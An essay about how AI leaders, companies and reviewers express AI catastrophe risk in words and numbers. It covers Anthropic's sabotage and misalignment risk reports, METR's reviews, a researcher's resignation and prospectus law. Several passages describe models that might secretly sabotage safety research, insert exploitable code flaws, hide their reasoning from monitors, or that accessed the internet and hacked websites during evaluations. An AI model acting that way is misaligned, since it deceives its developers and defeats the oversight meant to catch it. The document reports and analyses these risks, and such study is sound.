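| Signatories of the extinction statement (2023) | Human extinction from AI | None | None | None |
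| Demis Hassabis (December 2025) | Catastrophe from AI | None | "Non-zero" | None |
| Sam Altman (July 2026) | AI wipes out humanity | None | "Very low" | None |
| Lila Ibrahim (August 2026) | AI wipes out humanity | None | "Not zero" | None |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | None |
| Roman Yampolskiy | "Doom" | None | 99.99% | None |
| Yann LeCun | "Doom" | None | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | None |
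| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction from AI | Within three decades | 10–20% | None |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | "Doom" | "Shortly after" the condition is met | Up to 50% | AI reaches human level |
| Paul Christiano (September 2026) | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | None |
| Anthropic on its model Claude Opus 4 (2025) | The model's own actions contribute significantly to a catastrophe | None | "Very low, but not completely negligible" | Similar models and safeguards |

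Only Hinton's estimate and Christiano's from 2026 have an event, a deadline and a number.

### "Not zero" and "very low"

Fortune asked Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. She answered "It's not zero" and said that anything beyond that was "just me guessing". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had called the risk "non-zero" the previous December. Taken literally, both answers rule out only a probability of exactly 0%, so they have almost no content by Popper's measure.

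Ibrahim's refusal to go further seems to be honest doubt. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reports that Ibrahim was just as sceptical of Elon Musk's promise that AI will make money irrelevant, and that she doesn't think anyone can really predict the future state of the world. If she were only protecting herself, she would have less reason to express doubt about an optimistic prediction.

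But she evidently believes more than "not zero". She told Fortune it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk, and nobody would say that about a one-in-a-billion chance. An interviewer could have asked whether she would still think that if the chance were one in a million, or one in a thousand. Her answers would have given a lower bound on her estimate of the risk without requiring her best guess.

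She also said that if "we don't do anything" to reduce the risks or invest in the benefits, we will end up exactly where we don't want to be. This sounds much stronger than "not zero" because she presents the bad result as certain. But companies and governments are already doing something, so the condition will never be met and nobody can test the forecast.

In July 2026, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Altman called the odds "very low" but wouldn't give a number or even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He said that anyone willing to give an exact number must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

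This is a fair reason to refuse an exact number, but not to refuse a range. By saying "very low", Altman had already ruled out 50%, and presumably 30%, so he could have given an upper limit. The climate panel's "very unlikely" covers anything under 10%, and most people would find a chance of extinction close to 10% terrifying. In his defence, a number made up on the spot for a reporter may not be very reliable, as Friedman's overconfident NATO officials showed.

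Altman and Ibrahim may not disagree, since both answers would be true if the chance of extinction were 1%. Her "not zero" sounds like a warning because it draws attention to the possibility, while his "very low" sounds reassuring because it draws attention away from it.

Readers also cannot tell whether Altman has since changed his mind. In September 2026 he, Amodei and Musk called for AI development to slow down. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) writes that the three men feared the technology could become an existential risk. Altman may have raised his estimate over the summer, say from 0.1% to 5%, or he may have thought all along that a 1% chance justified slowing down.

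### A sentence that people with very different odds could sign

In 2023 hundreds of researchers, executives and investors signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Ibrahim and Hinton all signed. Three years later their public estimates of the chance that AI would turn out badly ranged from "very low" to 25%, although they were not all describing the same outcome.

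The 2023 statement is a recommendation, and people who assign very different probabilities to extinction can sincerely support it. A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people implies 8 million expected deaths, which is easily enough to make prevention a priority, and a 20% chance implies 1.6 billion. The members of the CIA's board also had very different probabilities in mind when they agreed on a sentence about Yugoslavia, but that sentence was supposed to tell officials how likely an attack was.

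The signatories' differences matter when a government has to decide what to give up. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% might support more safety research but oppose halting development, because AI could save more than 8 million lives. At 20%, that argument would be much harder to make. A legislator can't tell from the statement which of these views the signatories hold.

### Christiano's numbers and what reporters did with them

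Paul Christiano used to lead OpenAI's work on making language models behave as intended. In September 2026 he joined the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress now posed "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He added that most people could die if humans permanently lost control of a superintelligent AI.

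At the end of the statement, he gave figures of 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said these were his subjective beliefs, meant to show roughly how big he thought the problem was, and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

A reader who took Christiano's "meaningful" to mean 20% to 50%, as Wark's findings on similar phrases suggest, would have overestimated the probability he gave for the next three years, and would have overestimated his one-year figure by at least a factor of five.

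They also show that he expects the danger to grow. A constant 4% a year would give

1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%

over three years. To reach 15%, the risk in the second and third years must average about 6% a year, assuming no loss of control before then. "The very near term" conveys none of this.

Even so, the forecast would be hard to score. A year without a disaster wouldn't show that 4% was right. The event also needs a clearer definition, because if a company lost control of an AI system for a month, people might still disagree about whether the loss was irreversible.

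Reporters often replace such numbers with weaker words. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted "meaningful risk" but left out both of Christiano's percentages. Three years earlier, he told a podcast that there was perhaps "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level. Fortune (2023) included that quotation but opened by saying he had warned of a "non-zero chance" that AI could take control of humanity and even annihilate it.

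Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* began by reporting that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. It described warnings from researchers at Anthropic, where Evan Hubinger had put the chance at more than 10%.

None of these reports is false, because 4%, 10% and 50% are all above zero. But the reporters introduced the vagueness, and a reader who sees only the article may blame the speaker for it. This is the reverse of hedge drift, because a definite claim became harder to check. Anyone judging whether a speaker is evasive should look for the original statement before relying on a press report.

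Semafor also described Christiano as someone who had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and be made safe. His 2023 figure of 50% suggests that he was already worried by then, though a reader of that description might conclude that his worry was recent. The 50% applied only after AI had reached human level, while the 15% covers the next three years unconditionally, so the lower number does not mean that his estimate fell, as a reader who knew only the two figures might conclude. If he thought there was a 30% chance of AI reaching human level in time for doom to follow within three years, the two figures would agree exactly, since 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. He has not said that he got the 15% this way, but the example shows why the condition must be reported with the number.

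Some commenters on Christiano's statement argued about its tone. One thought he had softened his language because he was now a director, and that readers should try to imagine what he would have written otherwise. That is almost impossible to do with a word like "meaningful". He could have softened his percentages too, but readers can at least ask him to estimate the same probabilities again next year.

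### Percentages without a defined disaster

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said there is a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". The event is almost completely undefined, although the percentage makes the statement look more precise than anything Altman or Ibrahim said. "Really, really badly" might mean extinction, an AI-assisted dictatorship, a man-made pandemic or permanent mass unemployment. If unemployment reached 30% in 2035 and nobody had died, readers could disagree about whether the bad outcome had happened.

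Altman's "very low" has the opposite problem, because the reporter's question defined the event but Altman gave no number. The two men could agree completely. For example, Amodei might put extinction at 1% and lesser disasters at another 24%, and Altman might call that 1% "very low". Reports that list Amodei's 25% alongside other people's estimates of extinction, as Royle's does, can lead readers to see a disagreement that may not exist.

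The same problem affects most figures for p(doom). Axios notes that some people use the term for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. An invented researcher might believe the following about the next thirty years:

- AI causes human extinction: 3%
- civilisation collapses but some people survive: 5%
- people permanently lose control of society, without extinction or collapse: 12%

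Her p(doom) is 3%, 8% or 20%, depending on which outcomes she counts. Two people with exactly these beliefs could appear on a list of p(doom) figures as an optimist and a pessimist.

Risk statements that don't specify a deadline cause further confusion. If the risk is the same every year, a 20% chance over thirty years equals about 3.7% over five. Someone thinking about the next presidential term and someone thinking about her children's lifetime will therefore give different answers even if they define doom identically.

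Axios lists a p(doom) of about 20% for Musk, 10% to 25% for Amodei, 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy's figure is the most extreme, but it has no deadline, so humanity's survival can never prove him wrong. With a deadline, it would be the easiest to test, because humanity's survival past that date would be enough to reject it.

Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI, gives the most complete estimate on the list, which Royle reports as a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. Hinton also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

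Ibrahim also calls numbers guesses, but she doesn't give one. Hinton gives a number and says it is a guess. His listeners learn that he rejects both 0.1% and 60%, and that they should not put much weight on the exact figure.

His later comments are less clear. According to Semafor, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". This doesn't commit him to 10%, because he could find 5% and 20% reasonable too. Semafor also doesn't say what period the estimate covers. If he meant the next decade, as Hubinger did, he may have become more worried since he estimated 10% to 20% over thirty years. His view may not have changed at all if he still meant thirty years.

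### Sceptics and optimists

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who founded the company AMI Labs, thinks the danger is exaggerated. According to Axios, he says that any guess about p(doom) is wild, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He gives no probability for either disaster and no time frame, so a listener's estimate of his view depends mainly on how likely she thinks nuclear war is. If she puts the chance of nuclear war this century at 10%, she might take him to mean 1%, but if she puts it at 1%, she might take him to mean 0.1%.

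LeCun's comparison is somewhat informative because it puts p(doom) below the chance of nuclear war. It might help a government that already has a budget for preventing nuclear war. It doesn't contradict the 2023 statement, which called for AI to be treated as a priority alongside nuclear war but did not call the two equally likely. LeCun could make his claim checkable by giving his probability of nuclear war by some date. Readers who thought that probability much too high or too low would then know how to adjust his view of AI.

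Other critics call warnings about AI "hype", which means exaggeration, so the meaning depends on what the critic thinks the true risk is. A critic who puts the risk of extinction at 1% can call an estimate of 25% hype, and so can one who puts it at zero. Unless they give a date, neither has made a prediction that could fail. A year without a disaster is only weak evidence for their view, because a forecaster who puts the risk at 4% a year also expects most years to pass without one.

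Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harms AI already causes, without trying to work out what the executives believe. Her claim could be true whether the chance of extinction is 0.01% or 20%, so it isn't evidence that the chance is low.

Her argument does imply a testable claim, that talk about extinction draws attention away from present harms. Her own article gives some reason to doubt this. She writes that opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms is growing across the political spectrum, more than three years after the extinction statement. She could reply that the opposition would otherwise have grown faster, or that the executives hope to slow it now. To settle the question, researchers would have to say in advance what drop in attention would count, and over what period.

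Some of the boldest promises about AI are easier to score than the warnings. Royle quotes Musk's claim to *The Economist* that "money won't matter in 2036", because goods will be extremely cheap and governments will pay everyone a high income. "Won't matter" is vague, but Musk gave a year, and anyone can check in 2036 whether prices are falling and whether such payments exist. He didn't hedge, so a scorer could reasonably treat the claim as a forecast close to 100% and give him almost the worst possible score if prices are still rising.

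### What "low" means in a company's safety report

Companies have more time to choose their words in a written report than their executives do in an interview. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on "sabotage risk" from its model Claude Opus 4. It defined this as the risk that the model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly weaken safety research or insert a flaw into computer code that a later model could exploit. In the report's summary, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the post announcing the report, describes it as "very low, but not fully negligible".

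Both versions set an upper and a lower limit without giving a number for either. For a catastrophe, "not negligible" might begin at one in 100,000, the UK government's usual minimum for its national risk assessment. "Very low" might extend to 1% or more, so the range would span a factor of at least 1,000.

Anthropic explained that it did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough "to reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate". This is an honest explanation, but printing each author's own estimate would not have required a consensus, and it would have shown readers how much the authors disagreed.

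The report's strongest feature is that it states the conditions its conclusion depends on: the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and Anthropic's "incomplete but nontrivial monitoring and security measures". If any one of these conditions weakened substantially, the risk might rise substantially.

"Nontrivial" here describes the safeguards and is meant to reassure, but it is as vague as it would be in a warning. Readers can't tell whether the monitoring would catch 20% of sabotage attempts or 95%.

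In February 2026 Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible", and in August it changed the rating to "low". Most press coverage led with this change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But nobody outside the company could tell whether Anthropic thought the risk had risen by half or by a factor of fifty.

The change may not even have meant that Anthropic found the danger more likely on its main argument. As quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company concluded that its claims implied a "very low" risk but rated it "only low due to increased uncertainty". This can make sense. Suppose the argument implies a risk of 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really 5%. The overall risk is then

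0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%

or more than three times as high. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell how much of the rating reflects the danger itself and how much reflects doubt about the argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also breaks the danger into parts. *Misalignment* means, roughly, that a model pursues something its developers or users would clearly object to. Pervasive misalignment appears in a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in narrow ones that tests could miss. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains that for each kind Anthropic multiplies the probability that it occurs, the harm it would do and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The post gives these ratings:

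| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Rating each part of a risk separately is more useful than giving a single rating, because a critic can dispute one part at a time. But ratings given in words can't be multiplied to get the overall risk. Anthropic calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says its harm is "somewhat likely" to be prevented. On the US intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. If "somewhat likely" is treated as "likely", 55% to 80%, the chance that such misalignment occurs and gets past the safeguards is between 1% and 9%. Anthropic must have meant something much smaller, at least after allowing for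 the chance that a misaligned model does no great harm, but readers of its report have to guess how much smaller.

### How METR tested the reasons behind "low"

An outside reviewer can check a risk rating of "low" by asking whether the evidence supports it, since waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would be useless as a check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in this way.

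METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each major claim on whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether its reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. METR read an unredacted version of the report, interviewed Anthropic employees and asked for further evidence, including on how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring. "Non-critical" in the table below means that METR found a significant problem but did not think it changed the report's main conclusion.

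| Claim about Claude Opus 4 | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially ones longer than tens of minutes | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
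| Its contribution to catastrophic risk is very low | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |

Some of these claims, unlike the overall rating, can be tested directly. METR had measured the length of the software tasks the model could complete. It thought that a very expensive set-up, such as one that generated a thousand answers and took a vote, might let the model do hour-long tasks reliably. But it thought the model would still be far short of the abilities needed for serious sabotage, so the conclusion did not change.

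METR had a bigger objection to the second claim. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would reveal its deception in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might behave badly by something like instinct, without writing down a plan. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence in the report, but METR still thought such behaviour unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was low.

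METR also asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. This is close to Popper's demand that people agree beforehand on what would refute a theory. A company can meet such a request without giving a probability. It could, for instance, say it would withdraw the description "very low" if its monitoring missed more than a stated share of planted sabotage attempts.

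In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

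Someone who reads only that a model's risk is "low" can't tell why it is low, and the reason affects whether later models will be safe too. If a model is safe because it was trained well, a more capable model trained the same way may also be safe. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, that protection weakens with every improvement.

The doubt about detection is just as serious, because a rating of "low" is evidence of safety only if Anthropic would be less likely to give it when the risk is high. Suppose Anthropic always reports "low" when the risk is low, and a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic would also report "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, the rating should lower her estimate only to about 8%, but if it would do so 10% of the time, her estimate should fall to about 1%.

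The blogger thezvi notes that in Anthropic's own evaluations, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and there were three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after incidents at OpenAI. This is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's staff would notice deliberate sabotage, though it doesn't show that they would miss it.

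Anthropic's argument that it would catch such behaviour also has several steps. The LessWrong post sets out four: a misaligned model would make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic is watching, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it could then limit the harm. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 41%. To be 75% sure of the result, Anthropic would need to be about 93% sure of each step.

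Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published in November. That section covers the danger that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up too much for people to manage. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July. A company and its reviewers can use evidence to argue about whether such a threshold has been crossed, as long as its definition stays fixed. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk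 report.

A reviewer can also find a rating poorly supported without finding it wrong. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low".

These reviews are a form of process accountability, and they work only where a company explains its reasons in enough detail for someone to challenge them. The AI researcher Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies generally don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that the science of measuring loss of control is still at an early stage.

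METR's ratings are also in words rather than numbers. In its 2025 review, it called the risk from Claude Opus 4 "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment, without suggesting that the two terms meant different things. Ten months later, Anthropic changed its own rating from "very low" to "low", and news outlets reported the change in their headlines.

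## Pressures on those who speak about AI risk

A company can explain in a long report why it calls a risk "low", but an employee who posts a number on social media has only a few lines, and readers may repeat the number without the explanation. In September 2026, a senior researcher at Anthropic put a number on the risk of human extinction, and the reaction showed that doing so can harm both the speaker and his employer.

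### A resignation and a number

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) also quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

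Coxon gave an event and a deadline but no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems follow human goals and values, soon replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

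"More than 10%" only sets a lower bound, but it is far more informative than "not zero" because it states the floor. Hubinger also considered the risk from current models low, which is consistent with his figure for the decade. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% in the first year, it would have to average about 1.15% in each of the other nine to reach 10% in total:

1 − 0.999 × 0.9885⁹ ≈ 0.10

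He was worried about future systems that could improve themselves, not the ones people were already using.

News coverage led with the researcher's estimate and often changed it slightly. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, leaves out the decade. Maxwell's headline includes it but changes "more than 10%" to "10%". Her first sentence mentions his low rating of current risks but adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in his post.

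Two other Anthropic researchers supported Coxon. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

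Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development, said that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future. His argument relied on who had given the warning and would have been just as strong without the 10% figure. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

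By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the reach of Coxon's post partly to timing, since most Americans had come to oppose new data centres. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence for or against what he said.

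### Candour, blunder or marketing

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate "fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from an initial public offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

Others thought he was being honest. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* credits him with being the first senior person to describe the company's record honestly in his own words. His estimate was also fairly ordinary for the field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the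 higher figure is odd and shows how much such answers depend on the wording of the question.

Public relations specialists were more inclined to call it a blunder. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* advises companies to treat current employees who publicly back a critic as a trigger for a full crisis response. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) made the same point jokingly through mock warnings to investors, including one that a company might lose staff if it stopped letting them "scare the hell out of everyone" on social media.

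Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that, even before this episode, sceptics saw AI companies' warnings as marketing to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that this was his purpose. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. However, he still held shares in OpenAI.

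Sceptics also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) calls this an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message would arrange. The timing shows that Coxon wanted publicity, but not why.

Hubinger's post would be an unusual advertisement, because it told customers and investors that Anthropic had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build. But he may have believed every word of it and still have both embarrassed his employer and made its products sound powerful. The effects alone don't show which of them he intended.

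Some critics objected to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job will assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is probably right about how people hear the number, but they would also have deferred to Hubinger because of his job if he had written "a serious risk", and that phrase would have been harder to dispute.

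Giving a number has one extra drawback, because people can compare it with other numbers. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside hear it as a safety report, and almost nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. Hubinger could have avoided that comparison by writing "a serious risk", but the comparison is fair if he meant what he wrote.

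### What company leaders stand to gain and lose

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He was less direct when Anderson Cooper asked him that month whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". So8res is the pen name of Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence and is not a neutral source.

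Amodei had earlier given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". If he still believed that, he was calling a 25% chance "not all that high". He may instead have lowered his estimate, or been thinking only of extinction. "Not all that high" fits all three explanations, and it would have been hard to quote in a headline beside Hubinger's "more than 10%".

A chief executive has to satisfy several audiences. Investors like to hear that a technology is powerful, but they have little reason to ask about extinction. Suppose an investor is choosing between Anthropic's shares and a government bond, and thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will die. Both would be worthless if that happened, so the risk gives her no reason to prefer the bond. She has much more reason to worry about lesser disasters that would leave her alive with worthless shares, such as an accident that bankrupts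 the company or a government ban on its best model.

An investor may also worry that the company will put safety before profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount.

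In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), Altman said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would disappoint his investors if he had to pause or stop AI development. He also called OpenAI's share sale "ill-timed" because of safety concerns and said it wouldn't happen until 2027. But Nolan had reported a few days earlier that the sale was already slipping towards the following year, so the delay is weak evidence of a sacrifice for safety.

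A warning about AI risk can help or hurt a company in its dealings with governments. Company leaders who want rules that also bind their rivals need officials to take the danger seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. But officials who believe a warning may act against the company that gave it. Sanders wants to pause AI development, and TNW reports that in June the White House used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide.

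Many people suspect that the large AI companies want regulation because it would shut out smaller competitors. A reader made this argument under a blog post about Hubinger, and another replied that the cost of computing power already shuts out most smaller competitors. Stricter rules could have that effect, but leaders who ask for them may still be sincere.

Talking about danger helps a company hire people who worry about it. According to The State of AI, a news site, Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. That reputation is valuable to a company that lists losing key staff among its business risks. It also attracts employees who are likely to object publicly if they think the company isn't living up to it.

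### "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales in the US. A prospectus tells investors about a company's business, its finances and the "risk factors" that could reduce the value of its shares. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted risk factors on 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the prospectus of the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's.

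ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the filing's passage on human extinction, which is a single long sentence. In it, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several related warnings. The table applies the same questions to these warnings as to the leaders' statements.

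| Warning in the prospectus | By when | How likely | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI poses catastrophic or existential risks | None | "Could" | No "appropriate safeguards" |
| AI systems take harmful actions "independently and at scale" | None | "There is a risk" | None |
| Anthropic becomes less able to measure whether its models are aligned | None | "May" | None |
| The insurance industry can't cover a catastrophic accident | None | "May" | Such an accident happens |

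None of the warnings about catastrophe that these reporters quote includes a probability. The sentence on extinction also contains several hedges. It describes concerns that AI *could* pose a *risk* if safeguards are missing, so a reader who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion could still agree with it.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot". Anthropic wrote "Concerns have been raised" without saying whether it shares them, a habit Kent had criticised in intelligence analysts. Seven weeks earlier, Hubinger had written "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

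Some of the vagueness comes from a document's purpose. A prospectus covers harm to the public mainly because such harm might lead to lawsuits, new laws or lost customers. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing's long discussion of risks to shareholders includes little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus.

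### Why the law favours "could"

US securities law gives companies good reason to list many dangers without giving a probability for any of them. The SEC requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky, but not to estimate how likely each one is. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. An executive therefore needs at least a rough idea of the probability to decide what belongs on the list, but doesn't have to disclose it. Extinction is about as large as a harm can be, so even a tiny chance of it could be enough to put it on the list. A reader who sees it on Anthropic's list therefore learns almost nothing about how likely the company thinks it is.

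Companies also face more legal risk from leaving a danger out than from including it. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the documents for a share sale misstate a material fact or omit one needed to avoid misleading readers. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Investors are unlikely to sue over a warning about something that never happened, so lawyers add more warnings.

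A number would give shareholders who sue something definite to attack. Suppose Anthropic had written in the registration statement for a stock offering, "We believe the chance that our models will cause a catastrophe within ten years is below 1%", and an AI-assisted attack then killed thousands of people. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a filing isn't false just because it proves wrong, but it can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. Shareholders could ask what evidence supported the 1%, and whether the company had ignored employees who thought the danger much greater. Neither question would arise if the company had written only that its models "could" cause a catastrophe.

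The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements but excluded initial public offerings from it. Anthropic therefore can't rely on it for a forecast in its first prospectus. Where the safe harbour applies, broadly, investors can't win a private lawsuit over a forecast if the company identified it as one and gave meaningful warnings with it, or if they can't prove that the company knew it was false. An older court doctrine, "bespeaks caution", can protect forecasts in any prospectus if specific warnings accompany them, but judges don't all apply it in the same way.

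Once a company's shares are trading, it can usually claim the safe harbour for forecasts in its later reports. This allows a rough test of the legal explanation. If Anthropic goes public and still gives no probabilities in its annual reports, the lack of a safe harbour can't be the main reason it leaves them out.

The law is stricter about events that have already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet had told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed, although it had discovered a software fault that exposed users' private data. In 2023 the same court let a similar case against Facebook proceed. Facebook had warned that someone could misuse its users' data when, according to the shareholders, it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear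 Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Both cases concerned regular reports by companies whose shares were already trading, and the appeals court decided only that the cases could go ahead, not that the companies had misled anyone.

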